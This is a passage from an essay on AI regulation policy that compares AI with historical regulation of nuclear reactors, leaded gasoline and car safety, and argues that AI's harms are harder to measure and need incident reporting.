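Regulators can also commit too early to one version of a technology. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear power. Researchers were exploring dozens of reactor designs in the 1950s, but by 1962 American regulators accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The industry settled on light water reactors, which experts at the time didn't consider the most promising for safety or efficiency. An AI law written around today's chatbots could similarly commit the industry to them too early.

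Some rules could help both safety and incumbents. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill. An exemption could let developers agree to delay a dangerous model that none of them would delay alone. Unless Congress wrote the exemption narrowly, it could also help them keep prices high.

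### How regulation changed gasoline and cars

Governments have beaten powerful industries before. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound made engines run better, and leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in 1923. Several workers who made the compound died of poisoning in 1924, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research on whether lead in gasoline harmed the public.

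In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, working independently, estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The Environmental Protection Agency set its first limits on lead in gasoline in 1973. A national survey then found that average blood lead levels fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded gasoline. With this evidence, the agency ordered a further cut of about 90% in gasoline lead by 1986. A complete ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 73 years after the fuel was first sold.

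For part of this period, refineries could trade the right to add lead. A refinery that used less could sell its unused rights, so each gram had a price. This worked much like a Pigouvian tax and made it profitable to remove lead sooner. The campaign also had a powerful ally in General Motors, which came to want unleaded fuel because car makers needed catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits, and lead ruins the converters.

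Car safety regulation took almost as long. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress didn't pass a national safety law until 1966, the year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused manufacturers of neglecting safety. Officials first proposed requiring airbags or similar automatic protection in 1969, but the industry fought the proposal in court and in Washington, and airbags didn't become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

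American road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads, better medicine and drunk-driving laws account for some of the decline. The federal safety agency estimated that safer vehicles had saved more than 600,000 lives by 2012. Some economists objected that people in safer cars drive more recklessly, but later research has mostly found that such driving cancels only a small part of the benefit.

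Regulators could measure the harms from leaded fuel and car crashes with data that the companies didn't control. Laboratories could test anyone's blood for lead, and the police recorded nearly every fatal crash. Engineers had also already developed unleaded fuel and seat belts, so regulators didn't have to ban products that people wanted.

Few of AI's harms are this easy to measure. No blood test shows whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, and a developer may replace a model before researchers finish studying it. Lead and car crashes also injured people steadily for decades, which gave governments time to collect evidence and try again after failing, a chance they wouldn't have with a one-time catastrophe.

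Some businesses might support AI regulation. Insurers don't want to pay for AI disasters, and companies that AI agents could hack have a reason to want safer agents. Regulators most lack an AI equivalent of the crash record. Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act's incident reports would be a start. Worryingly, the act, as introduced, would stop states from requiring more in three areas, including both audits and incident reports.
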